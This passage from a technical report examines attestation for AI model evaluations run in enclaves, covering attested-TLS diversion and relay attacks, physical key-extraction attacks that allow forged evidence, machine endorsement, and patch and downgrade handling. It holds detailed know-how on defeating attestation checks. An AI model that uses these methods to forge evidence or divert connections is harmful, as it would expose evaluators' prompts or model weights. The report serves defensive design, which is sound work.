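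| Public numbers in the hash | The relay attack above succeeds |
| Role in the hash | An attacker may be able to send a compartment's own evidence back to it, if both compartments run the same program |
| Check of the serving compartment | The evaluator sends prompts to an unknown program |
| Check of the testing compartment | The company sends answers to an unknown program |
| Waiting for both checks | Prompts leave before the testing compartment finds out that the evidence is wrong |

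The steps are the same if the compartments run on different makes of hardware.

### Evidence inside the TLS handshake

Most engineers would build this exchange on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange temporary public numbers and the server signs the exchange with a long-term key. A certificate ties that key to the server's name. Attested TLS adds evidence from an enclave, and designs differ in when they send it.

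Intel's RA-TLS prepares the attestation evidence before the connection starts and puts it in the certificate. TLS-a, a draft standard, sends the evidence during the handshake and includes a random value from the client. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed both and found that neither verifies the server's identity, because the evidence replaces the usual certificate. An attacker can therefore redirect a connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave.

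On the TLS working group's mailing list, Sardar gave the example of a customer who wants to reach a bank's website. The evidence shows the customer that the computer at the other end has the expected software, but not that it belongs to the bank, so an attacker can divert the connection to another machine with the same software. The attack is worse if someone has extracted the attestation key from any machine and the maker has not revoked it. The attacker can then divert the connection to that machine and sign whatever measurement the client expects.

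Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, sets out the results from ProVerif, the tool that Zheng and Arden used on Decent, and tests five possible repairs to the TLS-a design:

| Property | RA-TLS | TLS-a | Best of the five repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The client has reached the right server | Fails | Fails | Holds |
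| The evidence belongs to this connection's shared secret | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The evidence belongs to the keys that encrypt the application's data | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row fails because of a circular reference, much like the one between measurements. TLS derives the keys for application data from the shared secret and a running hash of the handshake messages. If the evidence is one of those messages, the keys depend on the evidence, so the evidence cannot contain a value computed from the keys.

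In the model, the attacker controls the network and various keys may leak. The model assumes that the client already has the right reference values and public keys for checking evidence. It covers only a server that attests to a client, so the results do not automatically apply to a mutual exchange.

### How serious the relay attacks are

In later work, Sardar and colleagues started from a version with the diversion attacks already fixed and looked for relay attacks. They tested seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake, using random values, the server's public key, an early value derived from the session, and combinations of these, and all seven failed. The work led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in enclaves. The vulnerability has a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

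The attack is difficult because, according to Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the enclave uses in the handshake. The evidence covers this key but not the connection, so an attacker who has the key can sign a different connection and present the genuine evidence with it.

Sardar and colleagues argue that an attacker might obtain this key without reading the enclave's memory, for instance if faulty software generates predictable keys. A leaked key therefore does not necessarily mean that the enclave is leaking prompts too. They cite a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success, though they do not claim that this exposed any particular attested-TLS product. The attack works only if the attacker can get the key, but tying the evidence to the connection's own secret adds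 little overhead and removes one way for a single leaked key to expose everything.

Sardar and colleagues' list of published advisories mixes this design problem with other mistakes. According to these advisories, Cocos AI could accept evidence with an empty session field, and Contrast's generated policies missed some substituted images. Sardar and colleagues also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing and compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for hardware attacks. That comparison is weak because the physical attacks described below have no score.

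However, developers have taken the problem seriously. The Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its implementation in July 2026, and TLS-a's authors withdrew their draft the next day. In September, the company Privasys archived its versions for two programming languages and moved to sending evidence after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable at that point. An extensive review of Meta's service by the security firm Trail of Bits had missed the relay attacks, according to the abstract of an April 2026 talk, also called *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a general security review has tested whether the evidence is bound to the connection.

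### Keeping certificates and attestation separate

Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025), in *Separate but Together*, keep the ordinary certificate and add attestation to it, so either assurance can fail without undermining the other. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, explain that the evidence depends on the shared secret of the current handshake. Someone who steals the certificate's private key can therefore claim the server's name but cannot produce matching evidence. This approach requires a modified TLS library.

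A certificate keeps outsiders from diverting the evaluator's connection, but it does not stop the company from doing so. The company controls the serving compartment's name, so it can obtain a certificate for any machine it likes. The evaluator's only protection against this is the attestation evidence.

Diverting prompts to another genuine copy of program 17 can be harmful, even though the copy treats prompts the same way. Lanckriet and colleagues showed that a new copy starts with fresh counters. The company could also place that copy on a machine it has tampered with.

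### Evidence after the handshake

The compartments can finish an ordinary TLS handshake first, then exchange evidence that covers a value derived from the finished session. This avoids the circularity because the session's keys already exist. The compartments can also repeat the check later without opening a new connection.

*Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar and Jones, 2026) describes an implementation that supports attestation in both directions. It leaves the TLS protocol unchanged, but the software above TLS has to handle the evidence. It works well between servers whose owners control the software at both ends, which the company and the evaluator could arrange by agreement. It does not work in browsers or through the traffic-decrypting proxies that many commercial web services use. The serving compartment would therefore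 need a connection that stays encrypted as it passes through the company's network.

Sardar had a stake in this design, and its formal analysis was still under way in April 2026. The case against sending attestation during the handshake was then stronger than the case for sending it afterwards. Not everyone has accepted the conclusion. In August, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) were still revising *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, a draft that sends attestation evidence during the handshake and adds a later exchange for repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues object that the early evidence still involves no shared secret, and that the later exchange makes the early one redundant.

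### Holding the data until the check passes

TLSLatch, the system that Gu and colleagues built, adds attestation to existing programs without changing their TLS libraries or certificates. It protects a connection as follows:

1. The client starts an ordinary TLS handshake. A gate on the client's machine lets the opening message through and holds everything the client tries to send after that.
2. The server replies with its temporary public number. An observer inside the server's protected virtual machine records this number and confirms that it came from an active connection on that machine.
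3. The observer obtains evidence that covers a hash of the number and the server's role.
4. The client compares the hash with the number it received in its own handshake and checks the rest of the evidence.
5. If everything matches, the gate releases the waiting data and steps aside. If not, it discards the data.

The server can send its half of the handshake without waiting for the client's last message, so attestation and the handshake run at the same time. In the mutual version, the client's evidence covers the client's temporary number, and the server checks that evidence before producing its own, which covers both parties' temporary numbers. In the running example, each compartment would also have to hold its outgoing data until it had checked the other.

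The evidence covers the public number used to create the connection's secret, whereas the flawed designs covered a separate signing key. Gu and colleagues argue that an attacker who has stolen only the server's certificate key therefore gains almost nothing. For a random secret of ℓ bits, they bound the attacker's chance of recovering it by

2<sup>−ℓ</sup> + a negligible term,

which is essentially the chance of guessing it.

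The most demanding assumption in this written proof is about the software on the server. The observer must endorse only numbers generated inside the protected machine, and the secrets behind those numbers must never leave it. In the running example, the observer would be part of each compartment's measured code, so both parties would have to review it. The proof also does not cover TLS features that resume an old session or send data before the handshake finishes, so the compartments should switch those off.

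Gu and colleagues tested the mutual version between two virtual machines on processors from the Chinese maker Hygon. A 1 KB request and reply took 8.88 milliseconds, compared with 6.10 when only the server was checked and 2.19 with plain TLS. Sending 64 MB in each direction took 3.7% longer when both sides were checked than when only the server was. Checking both sides would add little time to an evaluation that opens one connection and keeps it open.

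TLSLatch also has a batch mode that lets data through immediately and confirms many connections together. In tests, confirmation came about four and a half seconds after the oldest connection in each batch. That might suit a customer who already trusts the provider, but an evaluator would learn that a server was false only after the server had received the prompts.

### What physical access does to the evidence

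Even a sound exchange relies on the signature on the evidence. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that let someone with physical access to a server read its enclaves' protected memory. On SGX and TDX, that memory includes the key that signs attestation evidence, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026).

Someone who has extracted such a key can sign evidence for any program, with any settings, and the signature still chains back to Intel. The attacker can put measurement 17, the agreed list hash and the right session hash into a report from a machine that runs none of the agreed software. Nothing in the protocol reveals the forgery, because the attacker takes part in the handshake directly and knows its secrets. A valid signature therefore shows that the software is genuine only if nobody has physically attacked the machine that the key came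 from.

Sakurai says a fix requires changes to the processor's built-in memory encryption and considers it unrealistic to wait for them in 2026. Sardar and colleagues list no CVE for TEE.fail or for WireTap, another physical attack, though they note announcements from Intel and AMD about WireTap. Intel has proposed a countermeasure, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which lets a verifier confirm who owns a machine.

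When the two parties are rivals, this weakens the protection an evaluator gains by checking the chip makers' signatures itself. A company that can extract a key from one of its own servers can obtain the prompts without a chip maker's help. It would have no reason to report the server as compromised, so the chip maker might never revoke the key. The Gemini pilot carried the same risk because it ran in Google's own cloud.

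It therefore matters who houses the machine. The serving compartment is the hardest to place because it holds the weights and receives the prompts:

| Where the serving compartment runs | Who could attack it physically | What that party would gain |
|---|---|---|
| The company's data centre | The company | The evaluator's prompts |
| The evaluator's premises | The evaluator | The model weights |
| An independent data centre | Its operator, alone or with either party | Prompts, weights or both |

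The testing compartment can more easily stay with the evaluator, who already knows the prompts. The company then risks exposing the model's answers and any internal activations it agreed to send, but not the model's weights.

Hosting the serving compartment in an independent data centre seems fairest, but it brings back a third party, which direct attestation had avoided. A company that keeps its weights on its own premises would have to let them leave, even if only in encrypted form. The evaluator would also need proof that the connection ends in that data centre and not at a server in the company's laboratory.

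### Endorsing particular machines

Sakurai's TEE Anchor provides this proof through a second set of certificates. An organisation reads the unique processor identifier of each machine it manages, checks it against the maker's signature, and signs a certificate for it. A verifier first performs ordinary attestation, then accepts the machine only if the identifier in the evidence or the maker's certificates matches one that the organisation has signed.

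Suppose an independent host has certified processors 301 and 302. The company extracts the key from its own processor, number 900, and forges evidence with measurement 17. The maker's certificate ties that key to processor 900, which the host has not certified, so the testing compartment refuses to connect. The company cannot change the processor number in the certificate without the maker's signing key.

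The launch policy would need another line naming the host whose certificates both parties accept. Both the compartments and the owners' key services would have to apply that line. If the key services didn't, the company could use forged evidence to obtain the prompts directly from the evaluator's key service.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on SGX and TDX. The prototype also supports AMD's machines and Arm's CCA, although Sakurai could test CCA only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

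The larger drawback is having to trust the host. The certificate shows that the host has claimed a machine, but not that the building is secure or the staff are honest. Sakurai excludes attacks by people who can physically reach the host's machines, including through poor management or a compromised supply chain. The host must also protect its signing key and revoke the certificate when it sells or retires a machine. If it forgets to revoke the certificate, a sold server will still appear to be in the data centre. In return, the host can revoke a certificate immediately, without waiting for the chip maker.

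An organisation's endorsement of its own machines reassures its customers but not a rival. If the company certifies its own servers, the evaluator learns that the company has physical control of the serving compartment, so a physical attack is possible. The endorsement has to come from someone the evaluator trusts not to help the company.

Other schemes make different choices about who vouches for the machine:

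| Scheme | Who vouches | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for machines it manages | Verifiers must trust that organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key tied to a cloud provider | AMD, for providers registered with it | SEV-SNP only, and meant for cloud providers |
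| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Needs the TPM to be sound, and each TPM report takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations, by majority vote | Registration needs costly measures such as physical witnessing |

Sakurai prefers TEE Anchor to the Alliance's shared registry because one organisation can set up TEE Anchor cheaply. The registry may still be worth its cost to a company and an evaluator who cannot agree on a single host to trust, since it is designed to let participants who distrust each other rely on the same record.

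Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor defends against diversion and relay attacks because, in Sakurai's view, an enclave's keys leak only through physical attack. Sardar and colleagues dispute that premise, citing predictable keys and faulty software. An endorsed processor can still run a program with a bad random number generator, and two endorsed machines can run separate copies of the same program. The compartments therefore need the session hash as well as the host's certificate.

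## How patches and policy changes are handled during an agreement

Software becomes outdated even on a machine that passes every check, so some of the versions named in a months-long agreement may be replaced before the agreement ends.

Suppose the testing compartment has sent 500 of its 1,000 prompts when someone finds a flaw in serving program 17 that lets the machine's operator read part of the program's memory. The company releases a repaired version with measurement 21. A policy that accepts only measurement 17 rejects program 21, just as it rejects program 18, which copies out prompts. The evaluator still knows exactly which program is running, but that program has a known flaw. A looser rule, such as "any serving program the company has signed", admits 21 immediately, but it also admits 18 if the company signs it.

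Short evaluations mostly avoid this problem. Trask and colleagues describe no procedure for a patch during a run, and their design shuts the enclave down once it has released the result. If the computation takes about a minute, as in the 2024 trial, the parties can start again. A patch causes more trouble in an evaluation that runs for days, or under an agreement like the example policy, which allows three runs before 31 March 2027.

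### One patch under four designs

With MAGE, both compartments contain the same list of unfinished hashes, so a new serving program changes both measurements. Under the toy hash, the repaired serving compartment measures 21 + 3 × 21 + 3 × 42 = 210, or 10 after dropping the first digit. The testing compartment measures 42 + 63 + 126 = 231, or 31. The evaluator has not changed its own code, but it must insert the company's new record, sign the testing program again, register 31 with its key service and relaunch. With the recursion method, both sides must also regenerate their source files, because each file contains the other program's source.

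With an agreed list, the testing program keeps measurement 42 and needs no rebuild. The owners sign a new file with the entries (21, 42), which changes the toy hash from 61 to 89. Both compartments have to restart because nobody can change a launch field while a compartment is running.

If the owners use a neutral component, they only need to edit its list. Each compartment has the notary's measurement, 11, built in, so the repaired serving program's measurement is 21 + 33 = 54. The owners sign the new list (54, 75), and the testing compartment keeps running and accepts the new serving compartment when it next asks the notary. If the component issues certificates, as MarbleRun does, the old serving compartment still has one, so the owners also need a way to make the testing compartment stop accepting that certificate.

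In the last design, the policy specifies a signer and a minimum version. For example, it might accept any serving program that the company has signed and numbered version 5 or later. If program 17 is version 5 and program 21 is version 6, the company can sign and launch program 21 without any action from the evaluator.

| Design | Serving compartment | Testing compartment | What else changes | Who restarts |
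|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the code (MAGE) | 94 → 10 | 19 → 31 | The shared list inside both programs | Both |
| List supplied at launch | 17 → 21 | 42, unchanged | Launch field, 61 → 89 | Both |
| Neutral component | 50 → 54 | 75, unchanged | The component's list, (50, 75) → (54, 75) | Serving only |
| Signer and version floor | Version 5 → 6 | 42, unchanged | Nothing at first | Serving only |

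The signer rule is fastest because it skips two steps. The first is raising the minimum version to 6, and version 5 still passes until someone does that. Raising the minimum is itself a policy change, and if the minimum is set in the testing program's code or launch file, that program's compartment has to restart. The second skipped step is the evaluator's review of program 21.

Under the other three designs, a careful evaluator reviews the differences between 17 and 21 before approving anything. That review will probably take much longer than rebuilding or restarting, so the designs differ less in speed than they appear to in the table. However, a restart erases the testing compartment's memory. With a neutral component, that compartment can keep the 500 answers it has already collected.

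### Limiting which programs need rebuilding

It is sometimes possible to rebuild only part of a larger group. Imamura's current tools regenerate every program when one changes, but the paper on the recursion theorem gives a more selective method. In this method, an arrow runs from program A to program B if A's code refers to B. A change to B can affect A only if some path of arrows leads from A to B.

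In an example with four programs, the serving and testing programs refer to each other, the testing program also refers to a logging program, and a reporting program refers to the testing program.

| Program that changes | Programs to rebuild |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Reporting |
| Serving | Serving, testing, reporting |
| Testing | Serving, testing, reporting |
| Logging | All four |

Programs that can all reach one another along the arrows form a cluster, or strongly connected component. If each cluster is drawn as a single point, the remaining arrows never form a loop, so the builder can start with clusters that refer to nothing outside themselves and work back along the arrows. In this example, the builder starts with the logging program, then builds the serving and testing programs together, then the reporting program. Every outside measurement a cluster uses has then already been computed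 and can be inserted as a constant. Only references within the cluster require the recursion theorem. Imamura proves that the resulting programs satisfy the original equations.

The method cannot help in the running example, because two compartments that refer to each other form one cluster, and any change to one requires rebuilding both. It also does not help a company with 20 evaluators if the serving program and each of the 20 testing programs refer to each other. Each testing program then refers indirectly to all the others through the serving program, so one evaluator's bug fix requires rebuilding all 21 programs. Moving the serving program's references into its launch field, as in the scheme by Momose and colleagues, removes the arrows in one direction, so one evaluator's fix no longer affects the others.

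### Rules that name a signer

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves let a key owner choose between an exact rule and a signer rule. The evidence includes PCR0, a hash of the whole enclave image, and for signed images also PCR8, which identifies the signing certificate. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, a key policy that names PCR8 keeps working when the image changes. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) gives the calculation:

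PCR8 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes ‖ SHA-384(certificate))

This formula includes neither the program nor a version number. Every image signed under one certificate has the same PCR8, including images with known flaws, so PCR8 alone cannot set a minimum version. A key policy could probably accept the agreed PCR8 but reject the PCR0 of each image known to be flawed.

Short-lived certificates would give some protection by retiring old images automatically, because AWS's tool won't start an image whose certificate has expired. The sample command in AWS's documentation creates a certificate that lasts 20 days. But a renewed certificate is a different file with a different hash, so each renewal changes PCR8 and the owners have to update their key policies.

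With a signer rule, whoever controls the signing key controls what runs. AWS's instructions have developers sign on the cloud machine, but Trail of Bits recommends using an offline one. Signing offline keeps thieves from using the key, but the company could still sign program 18.

Requiring a signature from each party would solve this, but Trail of Bits found by experiment that Nitro Enclaves check only the first signature on an image. The parties would need a single key that neither can use alone. Fireblocks' build enclave, which builds only source that several maintainers have approved, suggests a way to do this. AWS says the enclave receives the signing key from a secrets store only after proving its own measurements. If the required maintainers included one from each organisation, both organisations would have approved any image with the agreed PCR8.

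AWS recommends combining PCR8 with PCR3, which identifies the access role of the machine that hosts the enclave. The combination can stop an outsider from running a stolen copy of a signed image on another machine. It gives an evaluator little protection when the company assigns the role.

The opposite extreme is to freeze everything. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) considers a key policy that names one PCR0 and forbids all further changes to itself. Users could be confident that nobody would quietly loosen the rule, but fixing bugs would be difficult. A frozen policy would also keep releasing keys to program 17 after everyone knew about the flaw. The freeze is also incomplete, because AWS's support staff can restore a key's default policy.

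### Support labels in Confidential Space

Google's Confidential Space lets an owner use an exact rule for the program and a looser one for the operating system beneath it. The owner names the container's digest but accepts any operating system image with a given support label. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* defines the labels:

| Label | How long an image keeps it | Google's advice |
|---|---|---|
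| LATEST | About one month | Avoid it in policies for long-running workloads |
| STABLE | About six months | Use this one in policies |
| USABLE, with neither of the others | No stated limit | Deprecated and unsupported, so use at your own risk |

The newest image has all three labels, and debug images have none. An image can lose the LATEST label while a workload is running. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* list one new image a month from January to June 2026, including one on 20 February and the next on 24 March. A workload that started on 10 March under a rule requiring LATEST could have lost access soon after 24 March, when it next renewed its attestation token.

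From 1 April 2027, Google will remove the STABLE label from an image once its six months are over, which implies that an older image can keep the label until that date. An evaluator who wants a firm age limit now could also require a minimum image number, which the token includes (the June 2026 image is number 260600). The example policy stops releasing keys the day before Google's change, so the change would matter only if the parties renewed the agreement.

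Google can also remove STABLE from an image early if it discovers a critical vulnerability. Policies that require STABLE then reject the image without their owners having to edit them. But this is a weakness for an evaluator testing one of Google's models, because Google, the other party, decides which operating system images pass.

Launching a new machine for every run avoids much of this. Google designed these images to run one workload once, without permanent storage, and a new machine gets the current image by default. With three separate runs, the parties would have to handle an operating system patch mid-run only if it were urgent.

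### Version floors for firmware

The example policy requires processor firmware "at the agreed version or later". Neither party can rebuild this firmware from source, so they already rely on the chip maker for it. Trask and colleagues note that the key that signs the evidence depends on the firmware's security version. A machine therefore cannot report a newer version than it runs, and a verifier can reject anything below its chosen minimum.

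Intel maintains a minimum patch level that verifiers can adopt. After it fixes a flaw, it publishes new reference data, and machines without the fix count as out of date under that data. The older data stay valid for a time so that operators can update. Fortanix, a confidential-computing company, reports that this overlap was once at most six weeks. It grew to six months for the fixes of 12 March 2024 and to 12 months for those of 12 November 2024. An operator could therefore leave a published flaw unpatched for a year without the workload's owner being able to tell.

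Intel has since numbered its sets of reference data, so a verifier can request a particular set by number instead of accepting whichever valid set the operator supplies. The launch policy should state that number. A policy can also set its own grace period, because Intel's verification service reports the firmware's status, its date and any relevant security advisories.

A firmware floor has limits. Intel says its SGX reference data do not show whether an enclave's own software includes the fixes it needs. The maker can also set the floor too high. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explained that an oversight had made the service require a stricter microcode update than one flaw called for. A mistake like that could halt an evaluation on a properly patched machine. Once a processor passes its end-of-servicing date, Intel's newest reference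 data no longer give it a passing result, so the parties should check that date before they sign a long agreement.

AMD combines the patch levels of several components into one 64-bit number, with one byte for each. The IETF draft standard *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) warns that comparing these combined numbers by size permits downgrades. For example, if two components have minimum levels of 3 and 8, the combined minimum is 3 × 256 + 8 = 776. A machine at levels 4 and 2 has a combined number of 4 × 256 + 2 = 1,026, so it passes even though its second component is six levels too old. Comparing each component with its own minimum avoids this.

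AMD's firmware also has a commit command. Once an operator uses it, the machine cannot go back to an earlier committed version, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The draft standard lists the committed version separately from the current one, so a policy can set a minimum for each. With a minimum committed version, the evaluator would know that the operator cannot return to firmware below it.

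### Keeping old versions out

After program 21 is released, the operator still has the image of program 17, and the hardware will still sign evidence for that image. In a downgrade attack, the operator starts an old version to exploit its known flaw.

Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) makes it mandatory to phase out vulnerable versions "in a timely fashion" once their replacements are running. It gives no number of days. A companion document, Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), sets out the order of events:

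1. Before deployment begins, the verifier's policy adds the new version.
2. During deployment, the policy accepts both versions.
3. If deployment succeeds, the policy drops the old version.
4. If it fails, the operators return to the old version and the policy drops the new one.

The Consortium wrote this for services that run many nearly identical copies and have to stay available. Two compartments running an evaluation can usually stop for a day without serious problems. When the patch closes a security hole, an overlap mainly lets the operator choose the flawed version, so the parties should skip the second step. They should also not take the fourth step automatically, because going back to program 17 reopens the hole. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* says to preserve rollback values when the guest software changes. The parties can keep a record of the old values but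 stop accepting them.

Old signatures are as dangerous as old programs because an operator can reuse them. Both owners signed the neutral component's first list, (50, 75), so an operator could start a second copy of the notary with that list, and the copy would admit the flawed serving program. A version number on the list would not be enough, since a new copy has no record of later versions. The testing compartment has to recognise one particular copy, or the evaluator has to tell it which list is current.

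The designs that are more trouble to update let the evaluator enforce a patch through its own key service. With MAGE, the patch changes the testing compartment's measurement from 19 to 31. With an agreed list, it changes the launch field from 61 to 89. In both cases the key service can refuse the old value, so no new testing compartment that accepts program 17 can obtain the prompts. With a neutral component, the testing compartment measures 75 before and after the patch, so the key service cannot distinguish the two states and only the component can keep program 17 out.

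Trail of Bits notes that changes to a key policy may also take time to reach all of AWS's systems. Each owner should therefore test the new policy by launching the old version without secret data and confirming that the key service refuses it.

### Terms for the agreement

None of these sources gives complete terms for two organisations that distrust each other. The table combines their advice with inferences from the worked case. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

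| Subject | Possible term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Each party reports a flaw that could expose the other's data within two days of confirming it | Inference |
| Ordinary updates | Both parties approve the new values before launch, and the update waits until the current run ends | NVIDIA and the Confidential Computing Consortium for updating values first; the waiting is inference |
| Emergency stop | Either party may stop key release alone, and must record who did so, why, what it affected and how recovery will be approved | NVIDIA for the record; the right to act alone is inference |
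| Emergency fix | A repaired program needs both approvals, however urgent it is | Inference |
| Old versions | Both key services refuse the flawed version from the moment either party stops the run | Confidential Computing Consortium for phasing it out; the timing is inference |
| Refusal | If the parties have not agreed on a fix after 14 days, the run ends and either may publish that fact | Inference |
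| Running sessions | The testing compartment needs new permission from the evaluator after every 50 prompts | Inference |
| Stored keys | After a flaw that could have exposed a key, its owner encrypts the data again under a new one | NVIDIA for retiring old keys; Trail of Bits for the limits of rotation |
| Results | Each score names the serving version that produced it | Inference |

Notice is harder to enforce when the serving code is secret, because the evaluator cannot look for flaws in it. The Consortium recommends that verifiers check a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. With that list, the evaluator could at least watch public databases for flaws in the libraries the company uses.

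The example policy requires two signatures to admit a program and one to stop, and this rule should also apply in an emergency. If an urgent fix needed only one signature, the company could announce a flaw and launch program 18 as the fix without the other party's agreement. A company expecting a poor score could still declare an emergency halfway through and never agree to a restart, but the other party's right to publish the circumstances discourages this.

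An emergency stop at the key services does not stop compartments that already have their keys. Whoever operates a machine can shut it down, so an evaluator that hosts the testing compartment can end the session immediately. If the company hosts both compartments, the evaluator needs something like the 50-prompt limit. The testing compartment would send the evaluator a fresh random number after each batch and continue only after receiving a signed reply that contains it. The host could not reuse an old reply or gain time by changing the clock. The testing compartment would send at most 50 more prompts after the evaluator decided to stop.

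The answers already collected are harder to save. Castes and Bugnion, in *Attestable Software Versioning for Stateful Confidential Computing*, point out that attestation ties an enclave to one software version and provides no way to upgrade it. They propose a way to move an enclave's data to new software without trusting the operator. A simpler option here would be to encrypt and store the 500 answers before restarting the testing compartment. If the evaluator alone held the key, it could read the full answers, which the example policy forbids. Each owner's key service could instead hold half the key and release that half only to the approved replacement.

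In AWS's service, a master key encrypts the data keys that protect the files. Trail of Bits warns that rotating a compromised master key leaves the old data keys decryptable. If the flaw in program 17 could have exposed the key to the weights, rotating the master key is not enough, and the company has to encrypt the weights again under a new data key. That protects only the new copy, because anyone who already has the old key and the old encrypted file can still read the weights.

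Whether the evaluator can combine scores from before and after the patch depends on the flaw. If it only let the operator read memory, the first 500 answers still came from the agreed model and their scores remain valid, but the evaluator should treat those prompts as exposed and not use them to test later models. If the flaw let someone alter answers or load different weights, the evaluator must discard the first 500 scores. Including a hash of the weights in the evidence would help settle whether different weights were loaded.

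The patch could also change the answers by accident, for instance by altering how the program formats prompts. To check, the parties can rerun a random sample of the first 500 prompts on program 21. Suppose they rerun 200 and every verdict stays the same. If the patch changed a fraction p of verdicts, the chance of seeing no change would be about (1 − p)<sup>200</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. They could then be fairly confident that the patch affected fewer than 8 of the 500 verdicts. If the model picks its words partly at random, some verdicts will differ even without a patch. The testing compartment should measure this variation by repeating a few prompts on program 17 early in the run, because nobody should restart that version later.
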